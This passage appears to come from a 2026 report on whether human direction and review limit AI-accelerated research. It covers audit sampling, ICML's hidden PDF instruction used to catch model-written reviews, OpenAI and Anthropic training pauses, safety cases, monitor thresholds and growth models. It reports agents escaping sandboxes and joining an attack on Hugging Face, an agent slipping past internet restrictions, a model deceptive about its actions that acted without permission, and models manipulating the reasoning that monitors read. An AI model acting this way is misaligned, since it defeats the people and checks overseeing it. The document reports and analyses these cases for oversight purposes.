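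For an audit to be informative, experts should draw the sample after the agents have finished, because agents with advance access to it could put more effort into those results. The experts should also sample what the AI reviewers rejected. Checking a random 50 of the 488 Erdős attempts that Feng and colleagues' AI checker rejected would have given a rough estimate of how many good proofs it missed.

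As the last column of the table shows, an audit can easily miss a rare fault. If one result among 10,000 contains a fault, 300 checks have a 3% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take 9,500 checks. Missing it hardly matters if the fault is a wrong constant in a minor theorem, but it matters a great deal if the result is a safety calculation for a bridge or if somebody planted the fault. An average error rate of 0.01% is excellent, but it doesn't identify which result will do the damage.

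Laboratories and journals can respond by having a person read every result whose failure would be expensive or hard to reverse, as some software teams do with risky changes, and auditing the rest. If agents do the sorting, experts should audit that too, concentrating on the results marked routine, where a dangerous mistake would otherwise go unread.

### Who checks the checkers

Any reviewer in this arrangement could be wrong, including the expert auditors. The checking still has to stop somewhere, and where it stops depends on the kind of work.

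For a Lean proof, the chain of checks ends at a short program that people can read. They need to read it carefully only once for all later proofs, but someone still has to compare the formal statements with the claims. In the swarm runs, an agent audit caught the faulty program behind the 269 optimisation bounds. Agents can therefore check checkers too, though an agent that shares the original author's blind spots might have missed the fault.

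For AI review of ordinary papers the chain ends at the experts who read the random sample. They miss things. In controlled trials, human reviewers found only between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. An auditor with a half day and a specialist's knowledge should do better than a hurried referee, but an audit can only count the errors that the auditors notice. If they notice a share $d$ of them, the chance of a clean result becomes

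$$(1-d\,p)^n$$

and 300 clean checks then put the error rate below $1\%/d$. With auditors who catch a third of errors, the guarantee weakens from 1% to 3%, and getting back to 1% takes 900 clean checks.

A field can estimate $d$ by planting known errors in some of the papers that the auditors read. The same method tests AI reviewers directly, and a program can plant thousands of errors and count how many the reviewers find without using any more human time. The method's weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. For example, a trial at Fudan University produced a chip optimiser that looked up its answers in an archive, an error that nobody would have planted beforehand.

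Auditing reviews therefore takes expert time. In the most detailed study so far, scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours grading the reviews of 82 papers, or nearly six hours per paper. Grading the reviews of 300 papers with the same care would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A conference with 28,000 committee members could easily manage that if it could persuade some of its best reviewers to do it.

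### Questions without a right answer

An audit needs a standard for what counts as an error. Auditors can check whether a proof is valid or whether code reproduces the published number. Novelty also has a right answer, although auditors may not find the forgotten paper that settles it. It is less clear that there is a right answer about a result's importance.

Suppose an AI reviewer judges which of 1,000 papers are important enough to publish, and experts reread 300 of them. If disagreement between NeurIPS review panels is a guide, the experts will disagree with the AI on perhaps a quarter of those 300, about as often as they would disagree with another panel of experts. The audit would not show whether the AI or the experts were right, and it could not detect an AI reviewer with better taste than the experts.

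Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest comparing judgements of importance with later outcomes, such as whether other people used a result or replicated it. This works in principle, but it is slow. A clinical trial will show whether the fibrosis group's protein is useful, but only years from now, when the model that reviewed the paper will be long out of use. The record would also be skewed towards published results, because people rarely use or replicate a result that a reviewer kept from being published.

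Shared taste among AI reviewers could do more harm than shared mistakes. Today an unusual paper can go from journal to journal until an editor likes it. If nine editors judge independently and each has a 10% chance of liking the paper, there is a 61% chance that at least one will. If the journals use AI editors whose tastes are as alike as those of Kohli's judges, the nine behave like two independent editors, and the chance falls to 19%. Nobody has measured how similarly AI reviewers judge a paper's importance, and an audit of errors would not reveal it.

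## Decisions people keep by rule

Under Premise 4, a person stays in the process either because AI cannot do the job well enough or because people have made a rule against letting AI do it. Better models will remove the first reason, but the second lasts until somebody changes the rule.

To tell whether people keep a decision only because models make mistakes, we can ask whether anyone would still object to using a model that never made one. The fibrosis group's statistician would probably be glad to let such a model check the gene data, but a patient in the first trial of the new drug might still want a doctor to answer for the decision to give it to them.

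Many rules rest partly on current technical limits and partly on principles that technical progress would not change. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) bases this rule on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so progress in those areas could end it. Tao's view that only a community of mathematicians can accept a theorem does not depend on such progress.

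### What a signature is for

The most common argument for human sign-off is accountability. When a decision does damage, somebody should have to explain it and bear some of the consequences, and nobody knows how to make a model do that. But a company can answer for its software's decisions as it does for its machines, so accountability requires a responsible person, who doesn't necessarily have to read every item.

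Reviewers' independence matters most when they are reviewing an AI. A model that judges its successor may share the successor's faults. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that checks based on a model's written reasoning are becoming less reliable, partly because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning. People have conflicts of interest too, since an executive who approves a model also wants to sell it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore wants AI companies to bring in outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with some outside evaluators.

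In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They want these limits even if researchers align AI perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

The first argument against sign-off is delay, which can be long even when the approver does little. Suppose an agent has ten one-hour steps to complete, and a manager approves each one the next morning. The work takes ten working days instead of ten hours, although the manager may spend only ten minutes on each step.

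The delay achieves nothing if the manager doesn't read the work. A manager who gets 30 requests a day can spend ten minutes on each, or five hours in total. With 300 requests, the same five hours allow one minute each, and the manager will probably start approving work unread. This can be worse than having no approver, because colleagues who rely on the work believe somebody has checked it. A manager who never refuses a request may have excellent agents or may not be reading. The company can find out which by slipping in a few requests that should be refused.

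### ICML 2026: a ban and its enforcement

The machine-learning conference ICML kept part of its reviewing human by rule in 2026, according to the organisers' account in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers under Policy A could not use a language model at all, while those under Policy B could use one to understand the paper and polish the review. The organisers assigned reviewers to Policy A only if they had chosen it or said they would accept either.

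The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, where a model would read it but a person would not see it. The instruction was to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. In the organisers' tests, most models followed it more than 80% of the time.

The phrases turned up in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed to Policy A. Of these people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors nominated to review in return for having their own paper reviewed. ICML rejected the 497 papers attached to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews, and discarded all the reviews they had written.

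The organisers say that they are not judging the quality of the reviews they removed, and some may have been better than average. The research community disagrees about AI in reviewing, and the rule protected a promise by Agarwal and colleagues that reviewers would use models only on papers whose authors consented. Using a model on any other paper would have broken that promise, however good the review was. The disclosure rule at ICLR, by contrast, can stay as it is when models improve.

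ICML's trick gave only partial protection. It mostly catches people who give a model the PDF and paste its answer into the form, so a reviewer who rewrote the answer could easily have escaped detection. The trick was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period.

Recht (2026), in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, calls the exercise a farce. He points out that the policies were based on a survey that 74 people answered, and mocks the organisers for checking every flagged review by hand. He argues that conference reviewing has become so mechanical that reviewers naturally hand it to machines. The survey was small, but its result mattered less because reviewers could choose their policy.

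The hand-checking probably took the least time. The organisers don't report hours, but at ten minutes each the 795 checks would have taken about 130 hours. Replacing all the deleted reviews, at four hours each, would take about 3,200. The published percentages imply roughly three reviews per paper, so reviewers could have spent another 6,000 hours on the rejected papers. The total is at most about 9,000 hours, or 3% of the time reviewers spent on the conference. Some of the burden fell on people who had done nothing wrong, including honest reviewers whose work on a rejected paper no longer counted and area chairs who had to find new reviewers.

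### Pauses at the AI laboratories, July to September

Events in the summer of 2026 tested OpenAI's statement that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. In July, agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments they ran in. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

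In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) cites early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability as a further reason. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it too had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

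In late September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. At about the same time it cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead without asking permission.

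In those weeks a human decision set the pace of the affected work. OpenAI had plenty of agents, and more of them would not have restarted the training runs. The length of the pauses also depended on how long it took to harden OpenAI's research systems, which required substantial engineering, so another kind of labour became scarce. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. That is a limit of ability, and people would presumably stop pausing for this reason if monitoring became reliable, though they could still insist on making the decision themselves.

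### Safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI proposed making such decisions routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use safety cases.

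*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety case. A colleague then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the team has to respond. A research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist all review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, which counts in their performance review.

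Signing off once per training run takes people little time compared with reading what agents produce. Three vetoes also make a bad approval less likely, though readers who work for the same company and read the same document will often miss the same flaw.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that such reviews would stop much. He argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so reviewers will fall back on unprincipled judgement while under pressure to let work continue. They would end up approving dangerous models, even if they had read every page of the case. Westover also objects that blocking only the release of dangerous models comes too late, though this applies less to OpenAI's plan, which also covers training.

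The shelved release shows that OpenAI's leaders sometimes block a release, but it is a weak test of the system. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. A veto of a model that customers badly wanted would be better evidence.

### Since October

By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that four days later Pachocki proposed that all developers agree on limits that none would cross until monitoring improves. He did not say where the first limit should be.

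Anthropic then slowed down, although no incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay until at least January in pre-training the company's next model. Pre-training is the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the pre-training delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security. Smaller-scale research continues.

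Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The post's author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because its share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

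Both companies say that going slower puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and Amodei wants some of these rules in federal law. Pistillo and colleagues describe competitive pressure to remove human steps, and that pressure would remain without such a law.

### Approving only what looks risky

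An organisation can ask people to approve only the changes that somebody judges risky, rather than all changes or none. This saves a great deal of time, and it makes judging which changes are risky the most important step.

In August, OpenAI used automatic classifiers to examine everything its models did with tools and pass possible problems to AI investigators. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries went to staff, who were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under the September guidelines, training pauses automatically when nobody responds to a priority alert in time. A distracted approver under this rule therefore delays work, which people notice, rather than letting something dangerous continue.

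Staff still see only what the machines flag. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous.

| Monitor's setting | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions flagged | Staff hours at five minutes per alarm | Dangerous actions nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1% | 9 of 10 | 84 | 1 |
| Relaxed | 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 9 | 3 |

The relaxed setting saves 75 hours of work a day but lets through two additional dangerous actions that no person sees. A manager who wants faster research will be tempted to choose it, and nobody will have signed off on those actions.

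People can also define the risky categories in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds such as High and Critical. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Written categories are harder to loosen quietly than a monitor's settings, but someone still has to decide what belongs in them. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety, security and alignment research, and the company decides which projects qualify for the exemption.

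### If AI review were better than human review

Some human sign-offs would still be worth waiting for even if audits showed AI reviewers making fewer mistakes than the best experts on every kind of work that auditors could test.

A person might occasionally catch a mistake the AI missed. If that happened once in 10,000 decisions, and waiting for the person cost $1,000 each time, the wait would be worthwhile only if a bad decision cost more than $10 million. The threshold would be higher if the person sometimes blocked good work. Few errors in theorems or software changes would cost that much, so journals and software teams could stop requiring a person's signature and keep auditing samples. They would not need the signature to preserve human understanding either, since people can read a paper just as well after it is published.

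Conferences could still offer human-only review, so that authors can decide whether to consent to AI review. Those who choose the human-only option could accept a longer wait.

The fibrosis group's drug programme lasts years, and an executive's decision to fund the chemistry takes only days of that, so removing the decision would save almost no time. A doctor should still have to sign off before the first patient takes the drug, because nobody can reverse a serious injury and the patient is entitled to someone who will answer for it.

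Delay is a much greater burden in frontier training. If a company finished a frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would take up about 15% of each interval. Anthropic also wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, which would take up two thirds to nearly all of the interval. That wait would apply only to research on more capable successors.

Human approval seems most worthwhile for frontier training runs, because an AI reviewer's reliability is hardest to establish there. Auditors can test the reviewer on thousands of papers but on only a few frontier training runs. If it judged 50 runs without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 6%, and a single mistake might be irreversible.

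## Whether the human limit lasts: growth models and a simple race

Rules reserve some research decisions for people, but people do most of their research work because agents are not yet good enough at it. Baumol's argument assumes that some tasks stay human, but agents are improving, and fewer tasks stay human each time people hand one over. Whether human time still limits the pace of research in five years depends on how quickly people hand over tasks compared with how quickly agents produce new results.

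Suppose people have $H$ hours a month for direction, review and sign-off, and each result they accept takes $h$ of those hours. Then

$$\text{accepted results per month} = \frac{H}{h}$$

provided the agents produce enough to keep everyone busy. With a fixed workforce, accepted output can grow only as fast as the hours per result fall.

Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 human hours a month, or about a dozen people, and needs 20 of those hours per result. It produces 100 results a month and accepts them all. Agents then raise its production 8-fold every year.

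| Hours per result fall each year | Accepted per month after one year, out of 800 | Accepted per month after three years, out of 51,200 | Human time per result after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 800 | 51,200 | 2 minutes |
| 4-fold | 400 | 6,400 | 19 minutes |
| 2-fold | 200 | 800 | 2.5 hours |

In the 4-fold case, the backlog grows by 400 results a month after one year and by 44,800 a month after three. People are the bottleneck in the strict sense, because doubling the staff would double accepted output and doubling the agents would add nothing. Yet accepted output still quadruples every year, so research can be fast even when people are the bottleneck. Doubling the staff would raise accepted output about as much as waiting six months.

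These rates are invented, but 4-fold a year has some basis. If the number of actions Claude Code takes between human inputs really doubled in six months, and each input takes as long as before, human time per action is falling 4-fold a year. Hours per result may be falling more slowly, since agents may now use more actions per result. In the 8-fold case, people would have two minutes to review each paper, which is not enough. The laboratory could keep up only if people read a small random sample and left the rest to AI reviewers.

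The hours per accepted result also include the time people spend on results they reject. If a check takes five hours and one draft in four passes, each accepted result takes 20 hours of checking. If checks become four times faster but only one draft in eight passes, that falls to 10 hours, a twofold gain instead of a fourfold one.

Some of the work may not shrink at all. Suppose that 18 of the 20 hours fall 4-fold a year, while the other two, in which an accountable person decides what to do with the result, stay as they are. Accepted output rises 3.1-fold in the first year, which is close to 4-fold, but only 1.4-fold in the third, and it never passes 1,000 results a month. If the laboratory instead handed over half of the remaining decision time each year, output would eventually double every year. Long-run growth depends on how fast tasks leave the human list, which is hard to judge from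 the first year's figures.

### An economy with a last human task

Jones and Tonetti study the same problem for the whole economy. In their model, new ideas improve the machines, so firms automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 and use the term "weak links" for the scarce tasks that hold back total output.

They first calculate what happens if machines become infinitely good at a fixed set of tasks that makes up a share $s$ of costs, while output on the other tasks stays the same:

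$$\text{gain in output} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

With an elasticity $\sigma$ of 0.3, infinitely good machines doing a third of the economy's work would raise output by only 18%. The gain depends heavily on $\sigma$. If agents became infinitely good at 95% of a laboratory's work, measured by cost, output would rise 3.6-fold with $\sigma$ at 0.3, 20-fold at 0.5 and 8,000-fold at 0.75.

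Then they let automation spread under two different assumptions. The first is that machines improve relative to people as they have across American private business since 1950. The second is that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
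| Human tasks that machines take over each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |

In the private-business version, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. In the computer version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. This happens because nothing in the model limits growth once no essential task requires people, and the infinite income shouldn't be taken literally.

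If a few tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. They compare an economy in which 3% of tasks always require a person with one that automates everything. In the private-business version of their model, the two economies grow almost identically for the next 75 years. So decades of growth figures might not show whether some tasks will always require people.

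Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a human task that could outlast the others. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still provide direction by deciding which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. On his account, growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

The slow result depends mainly on how fast machines take over human tasks. The list of human tasks halves in about 40 years at 1.7% a year, and in about 17 years at 4%. The Claude Code figure implies that human time per action halved in six months. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because coding sessions are only part of research, but the gap is so large that historical rates are probably a poor guide to an AI laboratory. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms automate research and ordinary production together. A laboratory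 could easily automate most of its research long before anyone automates a kindergarten, one of their examples of work that people will keep doing for decades.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Davidson and colleagues find much faster growth in a model with several research sectors. Discoveries in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. But ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedback effects together outweigh this growing difficulty.

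Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in one sector's technology speeds up discovery by 0.7% in that sector and by 0.4% in a second sector, and that the reverse also holds. If only one sector improves, its growth slows down, because each 1% gain speeds up its discovery by only 0.7%. If both improve by 1%, discovery speeds up by 1.1% in each, and growth accelerates.

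In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks as long as automation advances fast enough. In the laboratory example, this would mean that agents keep taking over parts of the two hours that seemed fixed.

The six-year simulation and Jones and Tonetti's result of several decades disagree less than those figures suggest. Growth can explode in both models, and in both it matters how quickly tasks stop needing people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that speed from history, while the simulation starts with software research that needs no people. Premise 4 is therefore already false for software research in the simulation, so the result shows what would follow if agents learned to direct and review, not whether they will.

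*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, one of whom also worked on the six-year simulation, tries to measure the loop as it is now. Better algorithms make AI models more capable for the same computing power. More capable models do more of the research, and the research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues want to know whether this can keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. That happens if

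$$\frac{\text{growth in efficiency}}{\text{growth in research effort}} \times \frac{\text{gain in research effort}}{\text{point of capability}} \times \frac{\text{points of capability}}{\text{gain in efficiency}} > 1$$

where efficiency means how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level, and the gains are proportional. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

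The calculation assumes that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year before agents did much research, so the ratio starts at 1. Based on the link between computing power and test scores, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point.

### How strong the loop is now

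Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any speed-up from AI. The median estimate in the later Anthropic survey was a fourfold increase in output, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by just under half, so each round of the feedback loop adds less than the one before.

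Another estimate they cite could reverse their conclusion. It puts the improvement in efficiency across the whole process of building a model at 10-fold a year. If research effort still only triples each year, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, so 9% is enough. But research effort has probably grown faster too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. AI companies know both growth rates but have not published them.

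The 9% is also an average over a period when models were getting more useful. If the whole 4-fold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The 4-fold gain is probably too high, and it applies only to people's own tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models, with computing taking much of the rest. If the elasticity between people and everything else is 1, making people four times as productive raises total research effort by $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6-fold. Doubling total effort would require people to be eight times as productive. Survey respondents outside the AI companies report gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which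 by the same calculation would raise total effort by 12% to 26%.

A 1.6-fold gain is about 3% per point over all 16 points, or 6% if it all came from the last eight, and both are below even the 7% threshold. So the conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself looks fairly safe for mid-2026, as long as people remain a large part of the cost that AI doesn't replace. That conclusion would weaken as companies spend more of their research budgets on running agents, because better models would then improve more of the work.

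Counts of code show larger gains. Anthropic reports that its engineers' quarterly code output has grown roughly eightfold within a few years. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says such evidence suggests that the technology is helpful rather than "a great leap". Both claims can be true. If writing code was half of an engineer's work and became eight times faster while the rest stayed the same, the engineer would be about 1.8 times as productive.

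*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into AI research with how quickly that research gets harder, in a single number like the reproduction number of a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models. Progress can still be rapid below 1, for example because companies keep buying chips, and an acceleration may not be visible until some time after the number passes 1. A company watching only its rate of progress could therefore overestimate or underestimate the feedback.

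### How an acceleration could fizzle

Even a loop that sustains itself may not do so for long. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and agents can improve only one of them. However good they get at it, the total cost never falls by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, as with making a program run faster, and least where they are hard to check, as with designing a new kind of model. The hard-to-check part would then limit overall progress, which is close to the bottleneck in premise 2. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can only get twice as fast.

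An acceleration could also stay narrow. Agents might improve quickly at software, mathematics and other work that a computer can score, and much more slowly at everything else. Human time would then stop being scarce for the work computers can score but remain scarce for the rest.

Time matters as well as effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that capabilities can't shoot towards infinity unless the time for each cycle of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. A human decision that takes ten minutes of work but two weeks of waiting has almost no effect in the formula for accepted results, but it could still rule out that kind of growth. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year. If capability doubled each time, it would still increase 67-million-fold in a year, so this limit wouldn't reassure anyone worried about speed. Training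 runs that last months limit the pace much more.

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, write for METR that the evidence for any one of these reasons is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters asked in August 2025 thought a large speed-up unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Those forecasts predate most of the measurements above.

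### Can more people learn to direct and review?

So far the workforce $H$ has been fixed, but it could grow quickly for a while because agents free the people who used to do the labour. In the fibrosis study, the group spent 900 hours on labour and 100 on direction, review and sign-off. If the students and postdocs moved entirely to checking and steering, the group would have ten times as many hours for that work. If hours per result fall 4-fold each year, this increase is equivalent to about 20 months of progress.

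The gain comes only once and is smaller than it appears. A postdoc can check an analysis of gene activity but may not be able to tell whether a drug company should care about the protein. A company may also prefer to cut its staff. Still, premise 3 is weakest here, because it treats reviewers as a separate group when most of them also do research labour. AI companies have also been expanding, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading ones grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025. Many of the recruits presumably came from universities and other companies, so the world's supply of experts grew far less.

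Training new people takes much longer. If researchers work for 30 years and their ages are spread evenly, about one in 30 retires each year. Doubling the intake of newcomers would increase the number of researchers by about 3% a year, and only after years of study. That increase hardly matters when the hours needed per result fall 4-fold a year.

Catalini and colleagues fear that people will lose training when agents take over routine work, a problem they call the missing junior loop. The loss would also take effect slowly. If no new reviewers entered, the number of reviewers would fall by a third in ten years. A laboratory in the 4-fold case would make up each year's loss in about nine days. If AI review stalled and hours per result stopped falling, the ten-year loss would cut accepted output by a third.

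The missing junior loop is therefore most dangerous if agents become good enough to take over junior work but remain poor at review for decades. That is possible, especially in fields where it takes years to find out whether an answer was right. The quality of reviewers matters more than their number suggests, because a field that audits AI review by sampling relies completely on its few auditors. Auditors who never did the work themselves may miss more errors, and the audit would then understate the error rate.

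As a remedy, Catalini and colleagues suggest practice on simulated problems, which they think could shorten the time to mastery. A student who checks 200 analyses with planted errors might learn to spot errors faster than one who produces four analyses a year. Nobody seems to have tested this against ordinary training. Someone could test it with two groups of students in a year or two, well before a shortage of experts would appear.

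### If chips or experiments run short first

Human time isn't the scarce input if something else runs out before it. In AI research the obvious candidate is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models, and 90% into experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. If each result needs an amount $e$ of experimental computing, and the laboratory has $E$ in total, the formula for accepted results becomes

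$$\text{accepted results} = \min\left(P,\ \frac{H}{h},\ \frac{E}{e}\right)$$

where $P$ is what the agents could produce with unlimited computing.

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory with a constant share of that stock can run about 3.3 times as many experiments of a fixed size each year as it did the year before. In the 4-fold case, the number of results its people can check grows slightly faster than that, so chips become the limit.

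How much the chips matter depends on how large an experiment has to be. If researchers learn something useful only from experiments nearly as big as the largest training runs, experiments have to grow with those runs, which have been growing 4-fold to 5-fold a year. The number of experiments a laboratory can run then falls by roughly a quarter each year. But if small experiments are good enough, and better algorithms cut the computing each one needs to a third every year, the laboratory can run about ten times as many each year, and checking becomes the limit again. This is why the two estimates of how easily computing replaces researchers, 2.58 and about zero, differ so much. Because the attempt to measure this was inconclusive, it is plausible but unproved that chips are the tighter limit.

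Some better algorithms may also work only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year in the largest models and 1.5-fold in small ones. In the extreme case, agents could discover excellent algorithms that are useless until the company has more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because their models kept getting larger, and might have found different ones if the supply of chips had stopped growing.

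If chips were scarce, reviewers would have less to do, and direction, here the choice of which experiments to run, would matter more. Suppose agents propose 10,000 experiments a month and the laboratory can run 100. The people in the earlier example could easily review 100 results. But a lead whose choices succeed one time in ten would produce twice as many good results as one whose choices succeed one time in twenty. Agents might also learn to choose well, though the evidence that they abandon ideas after weak tests is not encouraging.

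Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to find out which input is scarce, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A separate question about twice the reviewers would be worth adding. Managers might overrate whatever they are short of that week, but asking the same questions every six months would show whether their answers were changing.

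In much laboratory science, it is already fairly clear that the time experiments take limits the pace of research. The fibrosis group's cells need weeks to grow, and a robot that tends a thousand dishes at once doesn't make them grow faster. The group can still get more results by running more experiments in parallel. But when each experiment depends on the one before, as when the group follows up a surprising protein, four rounds of six weeks take about half a year, and adding agents or reviewers wouldn't shorten them.
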